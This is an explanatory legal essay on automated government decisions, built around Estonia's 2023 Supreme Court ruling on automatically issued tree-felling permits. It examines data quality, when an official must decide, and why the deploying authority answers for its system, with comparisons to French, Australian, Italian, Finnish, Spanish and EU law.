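# When a human must decide: automated government decisions and the duty of accurate, complete and current data

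## Automated administrative decisions and the law that applies to them

An administrative decision is an act by which a public authority settles, with binding effect, what the law gives to or demands from a particular person or company. A tax office makes one when it refunds overpaid tax, a benefits office when it grants child benefit, and the police when they refuse to renew a weapons permit. Authorities also adopt measures of general scope, which *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations* counts among administrative acts too, but the individual decision is the kind that computers now issue in large numbers. Private firms take decisions about people as well. Pilving and Mikiver (2020), in *A Kratt as an Administrative Body*, locate the difference in justification: nobody has to justify the use of a freedom, whereas an authority has to justify the use of power. (Ivo Pilving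 chaired the administrative law chamber of Estonia's Supreme Court at the time, and Monika Mikiver advised the Ministry of Justice. A kratt is a creature of Estonian folklore whose name Estonians now use for artificial intelligence.)

An automated decision is a public authority's decision in an individual case, produced by an information system without any official taking part. Estonia makes many such decisions. Nyman-Metcalf (2026), in *Estonia*, lists repaying excess tax and adding firms to the VAT register or removing them from it. The country's unemployment insurance fund has granted benefits automatically since October 2019 and has refused them automatically since February 2023. In Finland, the Tax Administration estimates that without automation it would need roughly 2,000 more work-years of staff annually, at a cost of at least €110 million. The public body that uses such a system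 to make decisions is the deploying authority, even if another organisation built the software or keeps the registers it uses.

### One child benefit claim, step by step

Parents in Germany currently have to sign an application to receive child benefit. The federal government's bill of 11 May 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes*, would let the family benefits office waive that application after a birth.

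The procedure begins with data that other authorities already hold. After a birth, the federal tax office issues the child a tax identification number and sends the benefits office the records of the child and the parents. The date these records arrive replaces the application date. The benefits office then retrieves the missing data, above all where the parents work and for whom. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026), a statement to parliament from the employment agency that houses the benefits office, explains why these facts matter. If a parent works in another EU state, that state may have to pay first, and Germany then owes only a top-up or nothing. The employer matters because some international organisations pay their staff a comparable allowance, which rules out the German one.

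Next the software applies the rules. One rule determines which parent receives the money, a choice parents now make themselves. Under the agency's plan, the parent who already receives benefit for an older child also receives it for the new one. For a first child, the money goes to the parent whose data are complete. If both parents' data are complete, it goes to the mother, because parents choose the mother in almost 75 percent of cases. The family can change the recipient for future payments without giving a reason.

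If every relevant fact is on file, no doubt remains about the entitlement and the office has a bank account number, it then sets the benefit and pays. Otherwise it sends the parents a letter with a code that opens a pre-filled application. The government wants this sorting to be mostly automated too, and it expects about 40 percent of applications to become unnecessary. The agency plans to start in March 2027 with second and later children, whose families it already knows. First children would follow in November 2027 at the earliest, since their cases depend on data from the pension insurer.

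The last step is to notify the person concerned. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, notifies people of automated decisions in the same way as decisions made by an official, and an automated decision must show that it was made automatically. In Estonia, the unemployment fund's automated decisions also include instructions for contesting them.

Automated decisions depend on the underlying data, meaning the facts about the person, place or event that the system reads to decide. The data are accurate if the recorded facts match the real ones. They are complete if the system has access to every fact that the law makes relevant to the decision, and current if they describe the situation at the time that the law makes decisive. A record of last year's employer can be accurate for last year and still produce the wrong benefit today. Sharing data between authorities can prevent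 some data problems but spread others. Estonian authorities read one another's registers through an exchange system, X-Road, and Nyman-Metcalf notes that the law forbids them to store the same information in more than one database. Registers therefore cannot contradict each other, but an error in the one permitted record reaches every authority that relies on it.

### How much the computer does, and by what kind of rule

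A partly automated decision is one that an official takes with the help of a system's output. The help varies widely. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes software that assigned millions of British residence applications to caseworkers according to the caseworkers' skills and experience. Other systems flag people for closer investigation. The Austrian employment service developed a system that estimated jobseekers' prospects from their age, gender, education, health, care duties, work history and regional labour market, and sorted them into groups with high, medium or low prospects. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, report that the service's counsellors were to make the final decision.

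How much control the official really has over the final decision depends on the office. In *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, a study for the Council of Europe, Wolswinkel (2022) calls the line between supportive and determinative systems somewhat artificial, since an official who lacks time or expertise may simply adopt the system's output. Tools that only sort applications can also affect the outcome. The British Home Office defended a tool that graded visa applicants by risk, based partly on nationality, by arguing that it only allocated applications. Palmiotto points out that applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were refused more often.

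A single procedure can also yield both kinds of decision. Norway's immigration directorate automatically approves some family immigration and citizenship applications and passes the rest to a caseworker. The terminology also varies. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) uses "automated decision-making" for technology that merely assists a decision, while Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

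Human intervention means that an official takes part in an automated procedure, before or after the decision. Human review is a narrower category, in which an official examines a system's output and has the power to change the outcome.

Automated systems also differ in where their rules come from. In the older type, a programmer turns the statute into instructions that the computer carries out the same way each time. Estonian land-tax statements work like this, and Pilving and Mikiver remark that they require no cleverness from the computer. Anyone with access to the instructions can trace a result back to the line that produced it, but such systems can still go wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithmic administration* describes a Danish tool that applied a rule about 225 hours of work in the previous year. A software error in the tool cut many people's benefits, and municipalities then had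 to check every case by hand, which took between 30 minutes and three hours each.

In the newer type, a program derives its rule from past cases. Developers feed it many examples in which both the facts and the result are known, and it adjusts a set of weights until its answers deviate as little as possible from the known results. The simplest version is a linear regression:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

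Each x is a fact about the case, each w is the weight that the program has learned for that fact, and ŷ is the estimate. If the program predicts the price of a flat, for instance, the facts might be its floor area, number of rooms and distance to the centre. Larger models combine many such equations, and often even their developers cannot explain a given result. Whatever its size, the model learns a statistical correlation with some rate of error, and no step in its calculation applies the statute.

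The two distinctions are independent, and Finnish practice combines them cautiously. The Finnish Tax Administration decides cases without an official only by precise rules fixed beforehand, and only where the decision calls for no individual consideration. It lets artificial intelligence support its officials but reserves the final decision for a human. Traficom keeps learning systems out of its automated decisions altogether. Hard legal problems therefore arise even without machine learning, because a plain written rule can fail to fit a case, for reasons that lie in the law as much as in the software.

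### Discretion, open legal terms and atypical cases

Discretion is an authority's legal power to choose between lawful outcomes after weighing the circumstances. For example, an authority may be free to order the owner of a dangerous building to demolish it or to let the owner rebuild it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), an Australian guide for agencies, treats the word "may" in a statute as a typical sign of discretion. It adds that the facts alone do not determine a discretionary decision, because the decision-maker must decide how much weight to give each one.

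An open legal term is a statutory word that someone must interpret for each case. For example, a law may allow only a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence, and no register records who meets that description. The Australian guide treats such terms as a form of discretion. Pilving and Mikiver list them separately, and the distinction affects how closely courts review a decision. When the Estonian police want to expel a foreign repeat offender, judges fully review whether the person is a danger, which is a question of interpretation. They review the discretionary choices, whether to expel and how long to bar re-entry, with more restraint.

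An atypical case has a legally relevant feature that the system's rules do not provide for. Pilving describes one in *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*. A Mr Tammer tried to renew a weapons permit through the Estonian police portal. He needed a psychiatrist's certificate, but waiting times were so long that he could not get one before the deadline. The portal accepted only complete applications, although Estonian law obliges an authority to accept an incomplete one and set a date for supplying the rest, as a clerk at a counter would have done. The Supreme Court excused the late application. Officials also work with standard solutions and internal guidelines, but according to Pilving and Mikiver they must keep the right and the duty to depart from them when a case is unusual.

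### The ordinary duties and the official they presuppose

Few countries have written a special code for automated decisions. Of the 24 European states that answered Wolswinkel's survey, nine had any legislation on them. The Law Commission of England and Wales includes a project on the subject in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), and Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* quotes the commission's view that this could be "the most significant current challenge in public law". Where there is no special legislation, the ordinary rules apply. Nyman-Metcalf reports the prevailing Estonian view that automation is just another way of performing administrative tasks, so every safeguard applies to the same extent. The purpose of Estonia's Administrative Procedure Act, published in the state gazette, Riigi Teataja, is to secure "participation of persons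 and judicial control". Most of Europe has counterparts to the Act's main duties, which lawmakers wrote with a human official in mind.

An authority needs a legal basis for what it does. When a statute gave a power to a tax board, it used to be understood that the people who worked there would exercise it. Once software decides, lawyers have to ask whether the board is still exercising its own power or has in effect delegated it. Sweden addresses this in its general procedure act, which allows decisions to be made by one officer, by several jointly, or automatically. Estonia instead authorises automation statute by statute, including for taxes, environmental charges and unemployment insurance. Pilving and Mikiver argue that a blanket permission to automate any decision could breach the Estonian constitution.

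Under section 6 of the Estonian act, as published in Riigi Teataja, the authority must also establish the relevant facts and, where necessary, gather evidence on its own initiative. An official who notices a gap can telephone, visit the site or ask for a document that no manual mentions, but an automated system uses only the sources connected to it. A fact outside those sources doesn't affect the result unless the designers have made the procedure stop when there is a gap, as the German bill provides.

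An authority normally has to hear a person before deciding against them. The American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr have suggested that software might, in some situations, be more accurate on average without a hearing than officials are with one. Pilving and Mikiver reject this as a justification because a person who falls within the margin of error can still demand a lawful decision, however good the statistics are. Their argument seems right for decisions that refuse a request or impose a burden. It is much weaker where the authority grants everything the person could ask for, which may be one reason why Norway automates only approvals.

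The authority must then give reasons: the legal provision, the facts that bring the case under it and, if it had discretion, the main motives for its choice. An official can usually explain a decision, but in Houston, where the school administration began using an algorithm in 2011 to end teachers' contracts, the administrator could not explain in court how the algorithm worked. Written rules make this duty easier, since the rule that produced the result is also the reason for it. With learned rules, a list of weights explains the calculation but not why the result is legally correct. Pilving and Mikiver anticipated programs that would compose plausible reasons from earlier decisions, and objected that reasons must be genuine. Much of what they wrote in 2020 about the limits of software is now out of date, but more fluent software does not by itself make the reasons genuine.

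Finally, the person must be able to challenge the decision, in many countries first before the authority and then in court. Traficom sends every request for review to an official, and the Finnish Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* offers review of automated refusals. The Finnish tax administration, by contrast, says that the law confirmed in 2023 allows it to extend automation to claims for adjustment, so a taxpayer's objection may itself be answered automatically. Courts usually examine one decision, but a fault in a system may lie in design choices that affect thousands, and the Law Commission considers judicial review "not well-suited" to dealing with such faults.

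All of these duties still apply when an authority automates its decisions, but the person who used to carry them out no longer takes part. The Estonian Supreme Court dealt with the consequences in September 2023, in a dispute over tree-felling permits. Which of these duties can a system meet, and who must act when it cannot?

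## The Estonian felling-permit judgment and the argument for a human decision

In Estonia, a forest owner who wants to fell trees sends the Environmental Board a forest notice describing the planned work. If the Board registers the notice, the registration serves as a permit. The Board issues tens of thousands of these permits a year. Pilving describes the Board's software as an "expert system", a program that follows rules written by people, and reports that it could issue a permit within seconds of receiving a notice.

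In May 2021 the Board registered ten notices for forest in Päraküla, a village in Pärnu County. The Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board* gives the total area as 8.5 hectares, including 4.4 hectares of clear-cutting. *Estonia's top court*, from the public broadcaster ERR News, reports only four permits, all for clear-cutting. These are probably the clear-cutting notices among the ten.

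The plots lay in a core area of the green network, which Estonia's Planning Act defines as a system of natural and semi-natural habitats that preserves different ecosystems and landscapes and balances the effects of settlement and business. Municipalities can set conditions for such land in their general plans, but Pilving explains that this municipality had set no specific ones, which left the Board with broad discretion. Nobody had programmed the system to consider what the green network required, so it registered the notices without anyone examining how felling would affect the network.

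A local environmental association, Päraküla selts, went to court, arguing that 20 endangered bird species lived in the area and that felling threatened the network. It also argued that nobody could tell whether the Board had considered biodiversity, because the Board had given no reasons. The Tallinn Administrative Court dismissed the association's two complaints in November and December 2021, and the circuit court agreed. The Supreme Court joined the complaints, and on 28 September 2023 its Administrative Law Chamber ruled for the association in case 3-21-979 and ordered the Board to pay €19,000 in procedural costs.

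RASK, the association's law firm, thought the fundamental question was what a core area is for and whether intensive logging fits that purpose. Automation became an issue in the dispute because of how the Board had issued the permits.

### What the Court held

The outcome rests first on a holding about forests, set out in the Supreme Court's digest of its own rulings, *Riigikohtu praktika ülevaade* (2023). Before registering a notice in the green network, the Board must check whether the network will survive and keep working as a connected whole if the felling goes ahead, taking other effects into account. If the general plan pays too little attention to the habitats in part of the network, the Board must still consider them when it decides on the permit. The permits were unlawful; the Court's spokesperson, Sandra Sommer, explained that the automated system had not assessed these effects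 case by case.

This duty rests on a very general provision. Vaarmari and Palts (2024), in *Raielubade andmise vaidlused kohtupraktikas 2024. aastal*, a review of felling disputes from Estonia's Environmental Law Centre, trace this legal basis to paragraph 22 of the judgment. The Forest Act lets the Board refuse a permit if the felling would breach a legal requirement, and the Court counted the duty to avoid environmental danger among those requirements. People must tolerate such a danger only if an overriding interest makes the activity necessary, no reasonable alternative exists and someone has taken the necessary steps to reduce the danger. These conditions consist mostly of open legal terms.

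The Court also limited the duty. It said that protecting the network does not require a complete ban on felling, or even on clear-cutting, and that a general halt to permits there would restrict owners' freedoms disproportionately. It rejected the association's climate argument because a single felling obviously cannot stop Estonia from meeting its climate targets, and because the Board had no guidelines for estimating the cumulative effect of many fellings or dividing a climate "quota" among owners. The Board did not have to copy the statutory ban on disturbing birds into every permit, although it could add conditions where it saw a specific danger.

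The Court also held that automated decisions are administrative acts like any others, and that the general principles of administrative procedure apply to them. The Forest Act, as published in Riigi Teataja, likewise applies the Administrative Procedure Act to its own procedures, including those for felling permits, subject to special rules. The Board must therefore give reasons for its decisions, and under paragraph 35 of the judgment it must explain why it rejects weighty objections. In June 2024, in case 3-21-2074, the Court added that administrative cost does not justify omitting reasons, because explaining any decision costs something.

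The Court then said that an authority using an information system is responsible for the lawfulness of its automated decisions. The authority must ensure that the underlying data are accurate, complete and current, and that the system follows every rule the law imposes. ERR News reports that if the available technology cannot meet these requirements, a human must also take part in the decision-making. Pilving, who chaired the chamber, says in his account of the case that authorities may automate standard discretionary decisions, but an official must decide complex or atypical ones. These two versions overlap but are not equivalent. The version ERR News reports depends on what technology can do, so the need for an official could shrink as software improves, whereas Pilving's depends on the kind of case. The reported version also requires only that a human take part, while Pilving's requires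 an official to make the decision.

The remaining holding is that the Board must announce a notice to the public before registering it, unless it can completely exclude a cumulative danger to the network. Publishing the notice in the information system is enough, and people could then have a week or ten days to respond. In such cases, the notice cannot be registered within seconds, whether a human or a machine decides. The Board and the Climate Ministry later took the view that a new rule met this requirement by making owners wait ten days after receiving a permit before felling, from July 2024. The Court rejected this view in case 3-21-2074 because the law requires the authority to involve people before it decides.

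### What was decided and what was said in general terms

Lawyers distinguish the reasons a court needs to reach its result from its more general remarks. The Päraküla permits were unlawful because the Board had not examined the green network and had not informed the public. The Court's statement that the Board answers for its system also contributed to the result, since it meant the Board could not use an omission in the software as an excuse. But an official who had issued the same permits by hand, without examining the network, would have acted just as unlawfully.

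The sentence about involving a human being is a more general, conditional remark. The Court did not have to settle whether better software might have assessed the network properly, because the permits were unlawful either way. Pilving's distinction between standard and atypical cases carries weight as the view of the chamber's chair, but it was not needed to reach the result either.

Later rulings have mostly dealt with the forestry side of the judgment. Vaarmari and Palts report that in February 2024 the Tallinn Circuit Court overturned a 2022 ruling on permits at Palojärve. The plans there set no limits on felling and said only that the green network should work, so the Board had to establish and weigh the circumstances before it could register the notices. In November 2024 the same court dismissed an environmental association's complaint about another plot in the network, because small-scale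 sanitary felling, which removes diseased or damaged trees, could not amount to an environmental danger.

The Board, however, reacted to the issue of automation. In Keskkonnaamet's *Teade* (2023), a letter to the Tallinn Administrative Court dated 5 December 2023 about eleven other pending cases, it conceded the complaints as far as they concerned notices confirmed in an automated procedure.

### A missing rule and an unexamined fact

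At Päraküla, the system had no rule for plots in the core of the green network, and nobody had established how the felling would affect the network. The county plan had correctly placed the plots in that core, and no false entry in a register caused the failure.

No register could simply have supplied that fact, because the effect of clearing a hectare depends on which species live there and how much of the surrounding forest has already gone. The same felling may be harmless one year and break a wildlife corridor a few years later. The Board could have corrected every existing record and still not known the effect. The data-quality problem was completeness, because the system lacked a fact that the law made relevant.

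In other felling cases, the error was in the data. Riigikontroll (2025), Estonia's National Audit Office, lists one in Nabala-Tuhala, where someone observed a habitat of lady's slipper orchids on 30 June 2018. The entry reached the register on 13 August 2019, but loggers had already clear-cut the site that spring. Even perfect rules would not have saved the orchids, because the habitat was not yet in the register. The audit office also lists a yew habitat on the island of Saaremaa and notes that the permit system cannot always detect a protected species on a plot, and in such cases issues a permit automatically.

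The Päraküla system had no rule for the green network, most likely because the Board did not think it needed one. ERR News reports that the Board's practice differed from the positions the Court took, and in the Palojärve case the administrative court had sided with the Board partly because the plans contained no specific ban on felling. On that reading of the law, there was no rule to program. The software probably did what the Board wanted, and the mistake was in the Board's view of the law.

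Pilving and Mikiver had described this danger three years earlier. They argued that a law must still be interpreted when it is translated into code, but that this happens while people build and adjust the system rather than in each individual decision. The people affected have no effective say at that stage, and the competent authority may not have one either. In the forestry case the Board apparently shared the mistaken reading, so their worry about the authority losing control is less relevant, but their point about timing fits well. A caseworker with a doubtful reading of the law can reconsider it when a striking case comes up, whereas a program built on the same reading will keep registering notices until someone outside the procedure objects.

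### The argument in five steps

The Court did not number its reasoning, but its holdings and Pilving and Mikiver's article together support the following argument:

1. The law that binds officials' decisions also binds automated decisions.
2. The deploying authority must therefore ensure that the underlying data are accurate, complete and current, and that the system applies every applicable rule.
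3. In some cases the system cannot meet these requirements.
4. The authority must still decide those cases, and decide them lawfully.
5. An official can do what the system cannot do in those cases.

So an official must decide those cases.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are legal premises, which a court can establish by interpreting statutes and the constitution. Steps 3 and 5 are factual premises, which depend on what a particular system can do and what officials actually do with the cases they receive.

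### The legal premises

Pilving and Mikiver argue that automated decisions must follow the same rules as human ones because the Estonian constitution allows the state to exercise power only in accordance with the law. An algorithm may guide that power only if the authority follows the law at all times. In their view, a decision always formally belongs to the institution that uses the algorithm, and that institution remains legally responsible. Estonian lawyers disagree about how much automation changes in practice. In *Arvamus eelnõule "Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus"* (2026), a comment on a bill about automated administrative acts, the University of Tartu law faculty objects that the bill's explanatory memorandum pays too little attention to effects on fundamental rights. This dispute is about which additional safeguards automated decisions need, and the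 ordinary rules still apply as a minimum.

Step 2, the duty to secure good data and full application of the law, requires an authority to investigate only the facts that the law makes relevant. The Court applied this limit in case 3-21-2074, where a man who lived near a planned quarry objected to the felling of forest that shielded his land from noise and dust. The Court held that the Board does not normally have to investigate how felling affects the spread of such disturbances, and that a forest owner has no general duty to keep trees standing for someone else's benefit. If the plot lies in the green network and the plan has no special rule, an adjoining owner must prove that felling would create an environmental danger on the adjoining land. A system that left out noise from a distant quarry would therefore not usually be incomplete in the legal sense.

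The fourth premise is that the authority must still decide lawfully. It therefore cannot keep issuing automatic permits and accept some unlawful ones for the sake of speed. Nor can it stop issuing permits in the green network until the software improves, because owners whose felling would do no harm should not have to wait for that. The Court rejected a general suspension because of its effect on owners.

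A municipality could still adopt a more detailed plan, with felling limits for each part of the network, and programmers could turn those limits into rules. Fewer cases would then need an official, because the municipality would have made the difficult judgments in advance, for everyone. The resulting limits might not suit every plot.

### When a system cannot do what the law asks

Pilving and Mikiver support step 3 mainly by distinguishing two kinds of legal rule. Conditional rules give instructions that apply when certain facts are present, and programmers can often translate them into code. Other rules set a goal without specifying how to reach it. Estonian planning law requires authorities to improve living environments, balance interests and use land reasonably. The Law Enforcement Act allows officials to order a responsible person to counter a threat. These provisions contain no fixed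 list of facts that a programmer could copy into code. The green-network check is also a rule of this kind, since it requires the network to survive and hold together without specifying how many hectares may be lost.

Pilving and Mikiver also point to situations that nobody foresaw. When a company invents a new cross-border tax arrangement, an official has to work out whether it is permissible planning or abuse, and earlier cases may not contain the answer. They doubt that a system trained on past decisions could ever develop the law further from those decisions alone. Most of their article is about such learning systems. The Päraküla software was much simpler and followed written rules. Pilving and Mikiver treat rule-based systems as less troubling, but warn that these can also break the law when they malfunction.

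For that reason the case supports step 3 less directly than it first appears to. It shows that a system *did not* apply a rule, but it doesn't show that no system *could*. Part of the remedy would have been easy to automate, because the software could have compared maps to find plots that overlap the green network and passed every overlapping notice to an official. Pilving and Mikiver mention tax refunds as an example of such sorting. Some notices in the network might not need an official. If small sanitary fellings cannot endanger the network, a rule could cover them, and this is presumably what Pilving means by standard discretion.

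It is harder to recognise which cases need an official. In December 2022 the Tallinn Administrative Court dealt with another challenge to automated forestry decisions. The claimants argued that there was no legal basis for using artificial intelligence and that it could not exercise discretion. According to Nyman-Metcalf, the defence was that the process used no artificial intelligence, only clear criteria set by officials, who also controlled the results. The court found that the claimants' rights could be protected because the authority could switch from a simplified procedure to a full one, with human intervention, if some parameters were unclear.

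That safeguard works when the system detects a gap, such as a blank field or a value outside the permitted range. At Päraküla the software presumably had all the values it needed, and it was not programmed to check for anything else. If a case is difficult because the program lacks a rule, the program processes it as an ordinary case. An authority that relies on software to pick out difficult cases therefore has to know in advance what makes them difficult.

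### Whether an official can do better

The claim that an official can do what the system cannot is the least secure of the five, although some good evidence supports it. Vaarmari and Palts describe a plot entirely within the recorded habitat of a white-tailed eagle. New protection rules for the site were still in the legislative procedure and did not yet restrict felling. The Board nevertheless refused the permit, relying on the general duty to avoid environmental danger, and the Tallinn Administrative Court upheld the refusal in December 2023. A program that checked only the restrictions in force would have registered the notice, whereas someone who understood what the pending rules were for could see that felling now would defeat their purpose.

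The Päraküla permits are a less encouraging example. If the Board believed it had nothing to check when a plan contained no specific ban, an official following its practice would probably have registered the notices too. Two courts, whose judges had legal training and time to consider the matter, found nothing wrong with them. Replacing the software with a person would have changed the result only if that person had understood the law differently from the Board.

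Officials also depend on much of the same information as the software. An official checking the register in the spring of 2019 would, like the software, have found no orchids recorded at the Nabala-Tuhala site. An official can do better by visiting the forest or asking an ornithologist, and the duty to investigate may require this, but it takes time. If the Board received 20,000 notices a year and an official spent one hour on each, the work would occupy about twelve people full time, and an hour would not be enough to survey breeding birds. Reserving officials for plots in the green network would allow much more time per case. The argument for a human decision depends on the official investigating, and it is much weaker if the official sees only the screen that the software has filled in.

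The Court asked the Board to consider each felling together with other effects. Software may well be better at part of this task, because a computer can add up thousands of registered fellings around a plot more reliably than a caseworker can. Judging how much loss the network can bear requires an ecologist and some legal judgment. The sensible arrangement is probably a partly automated decision, in which the program calculates the cumulative felling and an official decides whether it is too much. The requirement as ERR News reports it, that the process must also involve a human being, would allow this.

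Public notice may improve the decision as much as the official does. The association claimed to know which birds lived in the forest, and the system's rules did not use such knowledge. A week for comments would have let the association tell the Board before it decided. Someone would then have to assess the objection and, if it was weighty, explain any decision to reject it.

Pilving and Mikiver write that many situations require a "rational being" who understands what is peculiar to the case and, if necessary, creates a fitting rule for it. They say an official or judge should consider the history and purpose of the law, its connection with other rules, justice in general and the effects of the decision. This describes how a good official works, but they offer no evidence of how often busy officials manage it. They also argue that people must be able to debate openly what the law means, and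 that they lose this opportunity if someone has settled the meaning in code before the case arises. This second reason does not depend on officials being better at the task.

The article does not separate these two reasons, but they lead to different conclusions. If officials are needed because they judge better, an authority may do without them once a system can judge a forest as well as they do. But if the reason is that the people affected should be able to persuade a person, an official must still decide even if the software is more accurate. The Court's reference to available technology fits the first reason, and none of its reported holdings goes as far as the second.

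## Why the authority that uses the system answers for it

Nobody at the Environmental Board looked at the Päraküla notices before the software registered them. The Supreme Court still treated the permits as the Board's own decisions and held the Board responsible for them. People usually blame an official for a bad decision because the official could have decided otherwise, but no official decided on these permits.

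### The system as the authority's tool

The usual justification starts from the fact that the authority holds the power. Estonian law gives the power to register felling notices to the Environmental Board, which, as an institution, can act only through its staff, its standing instructions and now its software. A computer program has no legal personality, so it cannot hold a public power, owe anyone a duty or be sued. If the forest owners' permits were not the Board's acts, they would be nobody's and would have no legal effect. The permits did have effect, so the law has to treat them as the Board's acts. The duties that limit the Board's power also apply, whatever means the Board chooses to exercise it.

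Nyman-Metcalf reports that when claimants in Estonia challenged automated decisions, the authorities answered that such decisions are only a means of exercising state power and do not create a separate institution. They wanted to show that they had not handed their power to a machine without permission. That is a good defence, but an authority that relies on it can hardly deny responsibility for the machine's mistakes.

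In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the French Constitutional Council rejected one of the senators' objections to a law that allowed authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, namely that authorities would be giving up their power to it. The Council reasoned that the law only let an authority assess cases by rules and criteria the authority had defined beforehand, and that the authority could apply no rules other than the law in force. But the Council required the authority to control the processing, and any changes in it, well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system handled the case. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

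An automated system is comparable to a tool only if someone at the authority has decided what it does, as with a rule-based permit system. If a system changes its rules and nobody at the authority checks the change, the authority has not chosen the new rules, though it may still have to answer for the results.

### Does a decision need a human mind?

On a rival view, there is no decision unless a human has reached a conclusion. The Full Federal Court of Australia came close to adopting this view in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office had sent Mr Pintarich a letter, generated from a template, which named a lump sum of more than A$800,000 that would settle his debt, including interest. After he paid, the office said it had never decided to waive the rest of the interest, and two of the three judges agreed. They held that a decision ordinarily requires both a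 mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and that no official had gone through the mental process. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented and argued that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to automation.

The majority's rule that a decision requires thought benefited the tax office, although it sounds like a safeguard against machines. Someone who receives an official letter cannot tell whether anyone thought about it. Under this rule, an authority could withdraw an automated benefit by saying that it had never granted it, and a person refused by a computer might have no decision to appeal against. Australian social security law avoids this by treating a decision made by a computer program as the decision of the head of the department.

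A more protective version accepts that an automated decision is a decision but declares it unlawful. The regional administrative court in Rome took this approach in 2018, in disputes about software that assigned teachers to schools. It held that a program may never fully replace a human official's inquiry and judgment. Under this approach, the authority at least bears the consequences. But taken literally, the rule would also forbid a computer from refunding overpaid tax, which requires little judgment.

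Attributing the decision to an institution still leaves open who else answers for it. *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, a comment on the Estonian bill to amend the Administrative Procedure Act, argues that a reader can reconstruct a human decision from its language and legal logic. With an automated decision, it often remains unclear which considerations were decisive, and the decision can only be traced to the design of a system. The comment concludes that individual responsibility becomes weaker and that the law has to regulate it separately. This is consistent with the Supreme Court's holding, since the Board can be the right defendant even if no one inside it feels responsible.

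### Four parties and their responsibilities

| Party | What it answers for | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploying authority | The lawfulness of the decision, including the rules in the system and the data it uses | The person concerned and the courts |
| Software supplier | Delivering what the contract specifies | The deploying authority |
| Keeper of the register | The content of the entries and their correction | The people recorded there and the authorities that use the entries |
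| Official who signs | The official's own examination of the case | The employer and, in serious cases, the criminal courts |

No one signs a fully automated decision. In practice the parties' roles overlap, and the authority that deploys the system may also keep the register.

Private firms, working with the public sector, develop most of the technology that Estonian authorities use. The Tallinn Administrative Court addressed the consequences in a case about school placements (3-23-1142), decided on 4 July 2023, nearly three months before the Päraküla judgment. According to Nyman-Metcalf, the court pointed out that somebody orders an IT solution and sets the parameters for what it should do. If those parameters rest on wrong facts or depart from the law, the result will also be wrong, and the authority must correct it.

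That reasoning applies when the authority orders the wrong system, but a supplier can also build the wrong system from a correct order. The authority should still answer to the citizen, who has no contract with the supplier and no say in choosing it. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, likewise conclude that in EU law, public-law requirements set standards for the programming whether the administration writes the software or buys it. Since coding a statute means interpreting it, an authority that buys a system may also be buying legal interpretations. It needs a contract that lets it inspect and change them, or it will have to defend interpretations it has never seen.

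An official's signature on a decision does not show how much of it the official decided. Galetta and Hofmann call the false impression it can give a *trompe-l'œil* effect. It would be unfair, and not very useful, to put the main blame on an official who mostly relied on the system. It is fair to hold the official responsible for ignoring an obvious error on the screen, but hardly for a rule in the code that nobody disclosed.

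### How laws secure control over the system

Spain divides responsibility by function. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 defines automated administrative action as an act that an administration carries out entirely by electronic means, without the direct intervention of a public employee. Before using it, the administration must designate the body or bodies in charge of specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, of auditing the system and its source code. It must also state which body is responsible for the purposes of an appeal. A citizen who appeals therefore needs to identify only one body, even if several built and ran the system. However, the article does not require the designated bodies to understand what they supervise.

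Section 118 of Finland's constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected to earlier automation bills because they left unclear who would bear this responsibility when no official handled the case. Since May 2023, the Information Management Act has required an authority to document an automated procedure, monitor its quality and adopt a formal decision before putting it into use. Somebody at the authority has to prepare and adopt that decision, so what they did can be examined if the system turns out to be unlawful. Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, who led a comparison of seven countries for the Nordic Council of Ministers, describes Finland as far along in handling liability for automated decisions. The Finnish solution partly answers the Estonian complaint about weakened individual responsibility, because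 it moves that responsibility to the point when people choose the rules.

Italy reached its position through the courts. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry's software sent teachers to posts far from home, sometimes while lower-ranked colleagues received the places they wanted. In judgment 2270 of 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form and did not follow the Rome court's general objection to software. Such a rule must respect the principles of administrative law, and judges must be able to review it in full. The administration must balance the interests beforehand and keep testing and correcting the program. In judgment 8472 of the same year, the court set out two minimum guarantees. People must be able to know the model and its criteria, and the decision must be attributable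 to the body that holds the power to decide, which must be able to verify that the algorithm's results are logical and lawful. The court added that suppliers cannot keep their programs secret on grounds of business confidentiality, because a firm that supplies tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this requires.

The Italian and French rulings tie responsibility to the authority's ability to control the system. The Estonian holding on responsibility does so less explicitly, by requiring a human where the technology falls short. The difference matters to a citizen when a system produces a correct result that nobody at the authority can explain. The French Council would not allow that result to be the sole basis of the decision. The Estonian holding would not by itself rule this out, although the duty to give reasons might.

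The EU's AI Act divides duties between the "provider", who develops a system or has it developed, and the "deployer", who uses it. Under article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The 2026 amendment postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing whether someone is entitled to public benefits.

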